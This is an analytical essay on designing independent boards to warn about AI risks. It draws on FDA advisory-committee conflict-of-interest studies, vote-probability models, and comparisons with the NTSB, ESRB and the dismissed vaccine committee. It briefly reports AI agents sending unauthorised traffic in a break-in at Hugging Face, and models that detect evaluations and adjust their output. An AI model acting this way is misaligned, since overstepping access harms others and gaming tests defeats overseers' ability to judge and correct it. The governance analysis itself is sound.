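In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara looked for ties in members' scientific publications and disclosures to the government. Members with ties published more and won more public research grants. Using a model that estimates each member's skill and bias separately, Kyle and Camara found that members with ties had more of both. Removing the ties only slightly changed the chance of a vote for the drug.

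FDA advisers seem to have expected this trade-off. McComas and colleagues (2005) surveyed them for *Conflicted scientists* and found that many were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. But Lurie and colleagues found that on seven of the 16 committees, no more than a fifth of appearances involved a conflict, so experts without ties may be easier to find than the advisers thought.

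The FDA still removes few people. Its committees on opioid painkillers issued 496 invitations to members between June 2018 and May 2025, and 15 ended in a recusal, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In one case, the FDA let a member who owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms take part, because it needed the member's expertise and considered the interest too small to matter. The FDA has not published its criteria for such decisions since it withdrew its guidance in 2019.

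### What applies to AI boards

The finding that ties to several companies roughly cancel out may be the least safe one to apply to AI boards. A member who has worked for a drug's sponsor and for its competitors has financial interests on both sides of the vote. An AI researcher with grants from three developers would be in a similar position if the board were considering a warning about one developer's model. But if the warning said that advanced models in general had become too dangerous, all three funders would stand to lose, and each of her ties would give her a reason to oppose it.

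The 2005 painkiller meeting is the drug case most similar to a general warning of that kind, because the committee was judging several companies' products at once. It is also the case in which excluding members with ties would have changed the result. One meeting can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on the 76 meetings where exclusion made no difference.

The drug studies also include almost no company employees. Of the roughly 950 interests that Ackerley and colleagues recorded, six were jobs held by a member or a spouse. Most were consulting fees or shares, and 83 per cent of the consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less. The FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The Google DeepMind and Meta employees on the UN panel have much closer ties, as did the chief executives on the Homeland Security board. The drug results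 probably understate the effect of such ties, though nobody has measured it.

FDA advisers also vote publicly, and knowing that reporters and colleagues can look up their votes may restrain them from favoring their own interests. ESRB governors, by contrast, vote in confidence, and the EU's Scientific Panel doesn't have to publish its votes.

Indirect ties may be more comparable to those on an AI board, where an expert could work at a non-profit funded by a developer's investors. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often belong to charities. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked who funded those charities. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took money from drug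 companies, and at 11 per cent the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The representatives often hadn't mentioned the group at the meeting. Such ties belong in a section of the FDA's form titled "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes.

None of the studies can show which votes were mistaken. They measure how the votes of members with ties differ from those of other members, and in a given case the members with ties may have been right about the drug.

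### Why declaring an interest may not correct for it

If a member discloses her ties, her colleagues could give her opinion less weight. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea in a laboratory. One person estimated how much money was in a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. An adviser who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and only some of the estimators learned about that incentive.

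Estimators who knew about their adviser's incentive did not discount the advice enough. Advisers whose incentive was disclosed also exaggerated more than those who could keep it secret. According to Cain and colleagues, an adviser may inflate her figure because she expects the estimator to discount it, and she may feel that a fair warning entitles her to be less careful. Disclosure could therefore leave estimators worse off.

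In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers ran further experiments on both mechanisms. Cain and Loewenstein, working with Sunita Sah, later found a social effect too. People who learn of an adviser's conflict may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. Board members who have worked together for years could easily feel the same pressure when a colleague has just declared her shares.

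In some experiments, however, disclosure helped, and feedback, sanctions or professional norms seemed to limit the harm. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They argue that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but their argument seems right for expert boards. A scientist who has spent ten years working with a developer may sincerely consider its models safe, in which case her colleagues have no obvious lie to correct for.

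In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem of biased advice worse, and that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Board members also have reputations, but the people relying on their advice can't switch to another adviser when the board votes.

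An expert board also differs from these experiments in ways that may help. Unlike the estimator with the coin jar, board members know the subject and hear from colleagues who don't share the tie in the same meeting.

The FDA tightened its disclosure rules in January 2002, and members' statements became much more detailed at meetings about specific drugs. Lurie and colleagues found that the new rules had little effect on how often members had conflicts or had to withdraw. Disclosure is still useful, because officials can't recuse a member over a tie they don't know about, and researchers could not have done any of the voting studies without it.

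### A board of 15: an invented example

The drug results describe individual votes, but the important outcome is whether the board warns. A hypothetical example can connect the two. In it, a 15-member board faces a real danger. Each independent member votes to warn with probability 0.7, and each addressee-member, who belongs to an organisation that would receive the warning, with probability 0.3. No member's vote affects another's.

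If *n* members each vote to warn with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least *k* votes:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *i* members vote to warn. It is the number of possible groups of *i* members multiplied by the probability that everyone in one particular group votes to warn and the rest don't. With 15 independent members, a majority is eight votes, and the formula gives a 0.95 probability of reaching it. For a mixed board, the vote probabilities are calculated separately for independent members and addressee-members. The probabilities of all combinations that reach the threshold, such as six independent votes and two from addressee-members, are then added.

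| Board | Chance of a majority | Chance of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 independent members | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 9 independent members and 6 addressee-members | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| The 6 recused, threshold counted on the other 9 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| The 6 recused, threshold still counted on all 15 | 0.20 | 0 |

Six addressee-members raise the chance of missing the danger from 5 to 36 per cent under a majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, which the ESRB uses for publishing a warning, the mixed board would fail to issue a warning about four times in five. Recusing the addressee-members removes most of the added risk, but only if the number of votes required falls with the number of voters. The last row follows the EU panel's rule, which counts absent and recused members in the total. Eight of the nine remaining members would then have to agree, and the board would do far worse than if the addressee-members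 had voted.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.3 is large. Its odds ratio of about 5.4 is slightly higher than the one Pham-Kanter found for members of a sponsor's advisory board. If we instead use her ratio of 1.49 for sponsor-only ties in general, each of the six would vote to warn with probability 0.61. The mixed board would then reach a majority with probability 0.91 and two-thirds with probability 0.61. Recusing the six would gain nothing under a majority rule, because losing six fairly good votes would roughly cancel the benefit of removing a mild bias. It would still help under a two-thirds rule. So strict recusal makes sense for a member who works for a developer, but much less sense for one who once took a small consulting fee.

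A smaller board also issues more false warnings. Suppose there is no danger, and each independent member wrongly votes to warn with probability 0.2. A majority of a 15-member board votes to warn with probability 0.004, and a majority of a nine-member board with probability 0.02, nearly five times as often.

Whether recusal is worthwhile depends on how common real dangers are. Suppose the board considers 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real dangers. With the original probabilities and a majority rule, recusing the six addressee-members lets the board catch about 90 of the dangers instead of 64, and adds at most 18 false warnings. Most people would probably accept this for a catastrophic risk. If only ten of the 1,000 cases were real dangers, recusal would catch two or three more and could add up to 19 false warnings, which would lead some developers to delay safe models.

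### Shared mistakes and the size of a board

The formula assumes that members make their mistakes independently, but real experts read the same papers, train in the same departments, and may share an employer or a funder, so their mistakes are correlated. On the drug committees, a typical meeting had about 13 voters. If each had voted for the drug independently with probability 0.7, they would have been unanimous about once in 100 meetings, but 34 of Lurie's 76 votes were unanimous. Much of this agreement is harmless, because all sensible experts should agree about a very good or very bad drug, but a mistake that everyone shared would also produce a unanimous vote.

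Suppose that in one case out of five, all 15 independent members rely on the same test report and vote as a bloc, which is wrong as often as a single member would be. The chance of warning about a real danger then drops from 0.95 to 0.90, and the chance of a false warning rises from 0.004 to 0.04.

The shared report limits what a board can gain by adding members. In the 18th century the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority comes closer to certainty as the group grows. But with the shared report, even a panel of 60 would give a false warning about 4 per cent of the time and miss a real danger about 6 per cent of the time. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.2, the average of 15 votes is about as reliable as the average of four independent ones, and adding more members could never make it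 more reliable than the average of five.

A very small board has the opposite problem. If the members of Sibert's five-person committee were only as good as the others in this example, a majority would warn of a real danger with probability 0.84 and give a false warning with probability 0.06. To match the 15, each would have to recognise the danger with probability 0.81 instead of 0.7. Sibert expected her members to be better than that, and the formula also leaves out her point that people in large groups put in less effort. Edge and Liang's results on financial stability committees also support smaller bodies.

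Diversity helps to the extent that it makes members' mistakes different. A panel from 29 countries may contain many people who trained in the same few laboratories and trust the same safety tests. Adding one network security specialist who has never worked with them could help more than adding five more of their former colleagues, even if she is slightly less accurate on her own.

### Lost expertise and persuasion

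The example may overstate the benefit of recusal, because it assumes that the nine remaining members spot the danger just as often without their colleagues. Cooper and Golec's results suggest otherwise. If only the addressee-members understood how a model behaves inside a company, the others might recognise the danger less often without them. Even so, under a majority rule, recusal would improve on the mixed board until the nine members' probability of recognising the danger fell from 0.7 to about 0.56.

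People can also influence a result without voting. FDA committees hold a public session before they vote, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had paid for a speaker's flight. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial conflicts, a much more consistent result than for members' votes. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest* describes a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, in which 43 per cent of public speakers reported a conflict. Overall, 82 per cent of speakers supported approval, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*. Many were patients whom the drug had helped, so a session can be one-sided even when the speakers are honest. These studies don't show how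 many members changed their minds.

The FDA's committees have also had members who represent industry and can speak but not vote. In April 2025 the agency's commissioner said he would remove them wherever the law allowed, to reduce industry's perceived influence.

Members who stay silent can affect a decision as much as members who persuade others. Sean Tunis worked with a similar committee for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He told the conference that experts would criticise the evidence for a treatment in private, but almost none would do so in public. The committee eventually replaced yes-or-no questions with a rating scale, which let members express doubt without appearing to make the decision.

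If an AI board recused addressee-members only from the vote, both problems would remain. In the invented example, suppose the six don't vote but stay for the discussion, and persuade the other nine that the evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. If each of the nine now votes to warn with probability 0.6, the chance of a majority for a warning falls from 0.90 to 0.73.

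## Which board designs have been proposed, and what would protect them?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a small outside board with no members from the organisations it addresses, so it would never have to decide when such members should leave the room. They wrote it in October 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had publicly agreed that progress was too fast. Instead of testing models, the board would ask three questions of the organisations that build, fund, regulate or use advanced AI: who inside can stop a system, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

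An answer would count only if it named a person, gave a date, included a number that someone else could measure, and described a stop that the organisation had used or tested. An admission that the organisation had done neither would also count. The body would publish each answer with its own judgement and reasons.

### A small body outside the companies

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a board of five to seven members, drawn from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund that the body judges would have a seat. The body would be a foundation or association, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands. Developers and large investors would pay a levy into a common pool, with none contributing more than 20 per cent, and two years of funding would be committed before the first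 judgement. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. The body would show each organisation its judgement in advance and print the organisation's reply unaltered.

These rules are stricter than those of most existing boards, but they don't specify who would choose the first members, the step at which Google's council failed. The removal rule also doesn't require misconduct, so on a board of five, three of the other four members could dismiss a colleague for disagreeing with them.

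The funding cap has a similar weakness. It requires at least five contributors, and if exactly five paid equal shares and one left after a harsh judgement, the remaining four would each pay 25 per cent, which exceeds the cap. The advance funding would give the body time to find a replacement. Finding a neutral investor could be harder, since the paper notes that the same funds own nearly every large company in the world.

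Because this body would never examine a model, it could warn the public that nobody at a company has clear authority to stop one, but not that the model is dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate team inside each laboratory to assess that danger. The team would be paid from the pool and could halt certain training runs, releases and uses of autonomous agents. Only the outside body could extend an emergency stop. It would then be doing more than giving advice, and a group with one seat for AI safety research would be making a highly technical decision.

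They expect that durable oversight will need a law, because a contract binds only those who sign it and a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw. The outside body would dissolve if nobody took part within two years. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### Borrowing from finance and climate science

In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the developer Inflection AI, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board". They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to coordinate financial authorities across borders. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators send officials to it, and the Bank for International Settlements hosts and largely funds it. The officials decide by consensus, and their own institutions carry out most of the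 decisions.

A close copy for AI would therefore give every addressee a vote and, in practice, a near-veto. Its advantage is that officials who agree on a danger can act on it in their own countries, which matters more for a crisis that crosses borders than for a judgement on one company's model. The ESRB, by contrast, lets a majority warn a reluctant member.

Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Separate teams would build their own models of AI risk, and a central body would compare the results. This could reduce the shared mistakes that make large panels less reliable than they look, provided the teams didn't all start from the same safety tests. In the climate panel, the governments that approve the summaries also nominate authors and pay most of the costs. The workshop did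 not settle who would do these things for an AI panel. Participants recognized that it would be hard to insulate a body from developers and governments while keeping the legitimacy that comes from letting many of them take part.

### How air accident investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles that difficulty by letting companies take part in its investigations but not in deciding the conclusions. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could investigate the department's own part in accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Congress funds the board and its roughly 400 staff, and the board must send Congress a copy of any budget request it makes to the White House.

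When an airliner crashes, the board's investigators take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They invite the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join as "parties", because the engineers who built an engine can best explain how it should have worked. Parties supply people and documents and may propose findings, but they do not take part in the board's analysis. If a company withholds a document, the board can compel the company to hand it over.

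The members then vote on the probable cause and send recommendations to whoever can fix the problem, often the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Nobody has to adopt a recommendation, but the transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board along these lines. He wanted independent reviews before an organisation deploys an important system, monitoring while it runs, and investigations after it fails. If an AI board also copied the NTSB's structure, the president would appoint it, Congress would fund it, and developers and regulators would receive its warnings but not vote on them.

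### Does having no power keep a board independent?

Scholars have also suggested the NTSB as a model for managing systemic risk in finance. Neither the NTSB nor the ESRB has direct regulatory power, and a published comparison of the two suggests that this could help them stay independent and objective in the long run.

The argument works well for air accidents. The NTSB doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no certification decision to defend after a crash, and a manufacturer gains less by winning it over than by winning over the FAA. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the NTSB could criticise Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, which the FAA had accepted.

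A lack of powers does less to make the ESRB independent, because most of its voters run institutions that have such powers and past decisions to defend. American accident investigators are independent partly because they and the regulators are different people, and taking away a board's powers does not create that separation.

Having little power hasn't protected boards either. Google's council couldn't block a product, yet it closed before it met, and the Homeland Security boards lost all their members through a single memo. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The administration has argued in cases about other agencies that Congress can't impose such limits on the president.

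Strong powers also don't guarantee action. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. The comparison with the NTSB seems to support the narrower conclusion that a board may stay more independent without the power to regulate, but still needs the power to investigate.

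### Warning before the accident

Air accident investigators normally start with a wreck, so everyone agrees that something went wrong. An AI board may have to warn of serious harm before any occurs, using test results and small incidents that experts interpret differently. If a developer responds by delaying a release and nothing happens, critics can call the warning a false alarm, and nobody can check whether releasing on schedule would have caused harm.

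The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much time a board could lose by waiting for an incident before investigating. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An accident investigator would probably have started work after the break-in, about two months after those first signs.

Aviation's partial solution, in place since 1976, is to let pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish them. Some participants in the AI workshop wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help organisations share information about AI risks.

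*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes even earlier oversight, with developers telling the government about large training runs before starting them. Developers might later also have to assess the risks before training. Outside assessors or auditors could check those assessments, and some runs might eventually need regulators' approval. A board with access to the assessments could warn about a model before it existed, but it would be relying on forecasts of what the model might do.

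### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

Independent board members can lose their seats all at once, even when they do careful work. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who in the United States should receive which vaccines. The CDC can reject its advice, but insurers and some states use the recommendations to decide which vaccines to cover.

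On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies and that the committee had become a "rubber stamp for any vaccine". He also gave a political reason, that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. According to his department (HHS, 2025), the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, including 13 in 2024. The department's announcement did not identify any particular member's conflict.

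The available figures don't support dismissing every member. A study covered in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* found that reported conflicts fell from a high of 42.8 per cent in the early 2000s to 5 per cent in 2024. Research support was the most common kind, and personal income from vaccine makers was rare. These figures cover only the conflicts that members declared, and Kennedy cites a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97 per cent of members' forms. That finding is a reason to doubt the older figures, but it is weak evidence about the members of 2025.

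The committee also had a recusal rule. According to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, members with a conflict over a vaccine had to stay out of the discussion and the vote on it. They also couldn't vote on the manufacturer's other products or on directly competing vaccines. Kennedy could have enforced this rule more strictly or removed only the members with serious ties. Instead, he also removed members who had declared no ties, and lost their expertise.

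Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the new committee's votes. He found that Kennedy had skipped the "rigorous screening" earlier members had undergone, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy's Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*. He also found that the new committee probably broke the legal requirement of fair balance. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful vaccine experience, according to the ruling quoted by Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026) in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*. The government had argued that the committee was "purely advisory".

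The groups could sue partly because Kennedy had also removed them from the committee's working groups, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). If a government replaced an AI board that had no such outside participants, fewer people might have the right to challenge the decision in court.

The ruling blocked the new members without bringing back the old ones, so it didn't restore a working committee. The Justice Department complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". It appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said the order didn't explain why the law allowed that remedy, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block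 on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

Later that month, the department was seeking new nominees while the appeal continued, and the committee had not met since December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter linked to a group that is trying to join the case. If the delay pushes a recommendation for a new vaccine from December 2026 to January 2027, mandatory insurance cover could start in January 2029 instead of January 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

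Mass dismissals aren't limited to one party. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone, one of whom Kennedy had appointed to the committee, recall that the Biden administration replaced two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021. They say a court rejected the dismissed members' claims. A balance requirement may therefore restrict whom a government appoints but do little to protect the people it dismisses.

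A government can also limit what experts work on or see without replacing them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute, a testing body rather than an advisory board, shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security. When developers refuse to give the institute access to a model before release, nobody is required to tell Parliament or the public.

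### Six protections

The vaccine advisers already had fixed terms, which did not protect them. Staggering the terms matters because 13 appointments in one year gave the next administration a reason to object. If the 17 four-year terms had been evenly staggered, about four seats would have opened each year, and the new administration would have chosen a majority in a little over two years. On an AI board of nine that replaced one member a year, a government in office for four years could fill only four seats. But the nine-year terms would be a drawback in a field where technical knowledge ages quickly.

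A rule that allows removal only for cause needs to list the causes, such as serious misconduct or a concealed conflict of interest, and someone other than the appointing authority should decide whether one applies. The rule should also cover dismissing the whole board at once. Members could stay until lawfully chosen successors arrive, as NTSB members may when their terms end. Under an enforceable rule of this kind, blocking Kennedy's appointees would have left the old committee at work. But Brown's dismissal shows that such a rule protects members only if courts are willing to enforce it.

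A board also needs its own staff and a budget that lasts several years. Otherwise, the office that receives its warnings can slow its work without removing any members. The EU's Scientific Panel is vulnerable to this because the AI Office helps provide its secretariat. A levy on developers fixed by law would be safer than a voluntary pool, since a developer could not stop paying after an unfavorable report.

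The right to information should come with a deadline and a public record of every refusal. The board could then report that a developer had withheld its test results, even if it couldn't report what was in them. Even access to the model itself may not give the board conclusive evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their output.

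Developers and governments will often have good reasons to keep part of a warning secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful rule for records of companies' decisions: the content may be kept secret, but never the record's existence. A board could apply this rule by announcing each warning the day it issues it and publishing the technical details after developers have fixed the flaw. The board, not the warning's recipient, should choose when to publish.

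The addressee should then have to respond in writing and give reasons if it decides not to act. The NTSB's 90-day response deadline would be far too long for a model due for release next week, so the deadline should depend on how soon the harm could occur.

These protections can also give people more reason to try to control a board. ACIP only gave advice, but insurance coverage depended on that advice, so its membership was worth contesting. The greater the consequences of an AI board's warnings, the more its rules on appointment and removal will matter.

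### Evidence from addressees, votes from independents

A mixed design could use what addressees know without letting them decide. For example, a board could have nine independent members, with the six protections written into law. Parliament would appoint the members from a list drawn up by scientific academies, and a compulsory levy on developers would pay for the board. Developers, regulators and companies that use AI could give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote. Sibert's proposed committee for finance would also have excluded supervisors, but this design would give them a formal way to be heard.

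Suppose the board's staff suspect that a model due for release in three weeks can break into hospital networks. The developer gives the board its test results, and its engineers say the test network had weaker defences than a real hospital's. A hospital's security chief replies that many hospitals are no better protected and need six weeks to install fixes. The staff repeat the test on a more realistic network. Everyone with a stake in the decision then leaves, and the nine board members discuss the evidence and vote.

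Six board members vote to warn, and three vote against because the repeated test succeeded only twice in 20 attempts. The developer gets two days to correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. The board then publishes the warning, the minority's reasons and the developer's reply together, leaving out the dangerous details. The regulator has a week to announce what it will do.

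Minority statements are just as useful when the board votes not to warn. Suppose the nine members are as accurate as the independent members in the earlier invented example, who each vote to warn with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Readers who learn only that the board didn't warn will be reassured, because that result is about ten times as likely when there is no danger.

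| Votes to warn, out of nine | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more (the board warns) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2 or fewer | less than 0.01 | 0.74 |

A published split of four to five settles almost nothing, because it is about equally likely whether or not there is danger. For a catastrophic risk, that would justify another test. A statement by only three members gives much less reason to suspect danger, because three votes for danger are about eight times as likely when there is none.

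Access would still be the design's most serious weakness. Developers could send the staff more documents than they could read or interpret a request narrowly, and the board might not know what to ask for unless it had a member who had recently worked for a developer. Former employees could help if they had sold their shares and waited a year or two before joining. Evidence sessions can also be one-sided, as the drug committees' public hearings were, so the board would need to look for witnesses with opposing interests.

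Recipients of a warning may find it easier to reject if they had no vote on it, unlike the ESRB's central bankers, who adopt the warnings addressed to them. A developer or a minister could dismiss the views of nine unelected experts. Appointment by parliament and a published reply would help, but probably not as much as having taken part in the decision.

The board would also be expensive, because it would need well-paid specialists and a great deal of computing power. Part-time professors couldn't repeat a technical test in three weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the largest laboratories absorb the fixed costs of oversight most easily, which is a reason to base the levy on a developer's size or the capability of its models.

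Nine qualified people without ties to developers shouldn't be impossible to find. But the staff would need similar skills, and developers would try to hire the same people. A long ban on joining a developer afterwards would protect the board's independence but put off some of the best candidates.

No existing board combines all these features, and each arrangement would have to change something different to get closer to them.

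| | Board of addressees (ESRB) | Board created by a developer | Regulator's panel (EU Scientific Panel) | Separate international body (UN panel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Mostly by office, under EU law | By the company or its directors | By the European Commission | By the UN General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Expertise | Strong on finance, limited on AI | Varies with the company's choices | Strong on AI, with no current developer employees | Broad, including some company employees |
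| Access | Members' own knowledge; detailed data on request | What managers show it; directors can demand more | Developers' documents only through the AI Office | No right to developers' documents |
| Power to warn | Majority of voting members present | Can warn company leaders; some committees of directors can delay a release | Majority of all members, 31 of 60 | No formal warnings, but can issue briefs |
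| Power to publish | Two-thirds of votes cast | Depends on the company's rules | No duty on anyone to publish an alert | Can publish without government approval |
| Main weakness | Members judge their own institutions | The company it may need to warn controls its creation | Depends on the regulator it alerts | Nobody has to respond |
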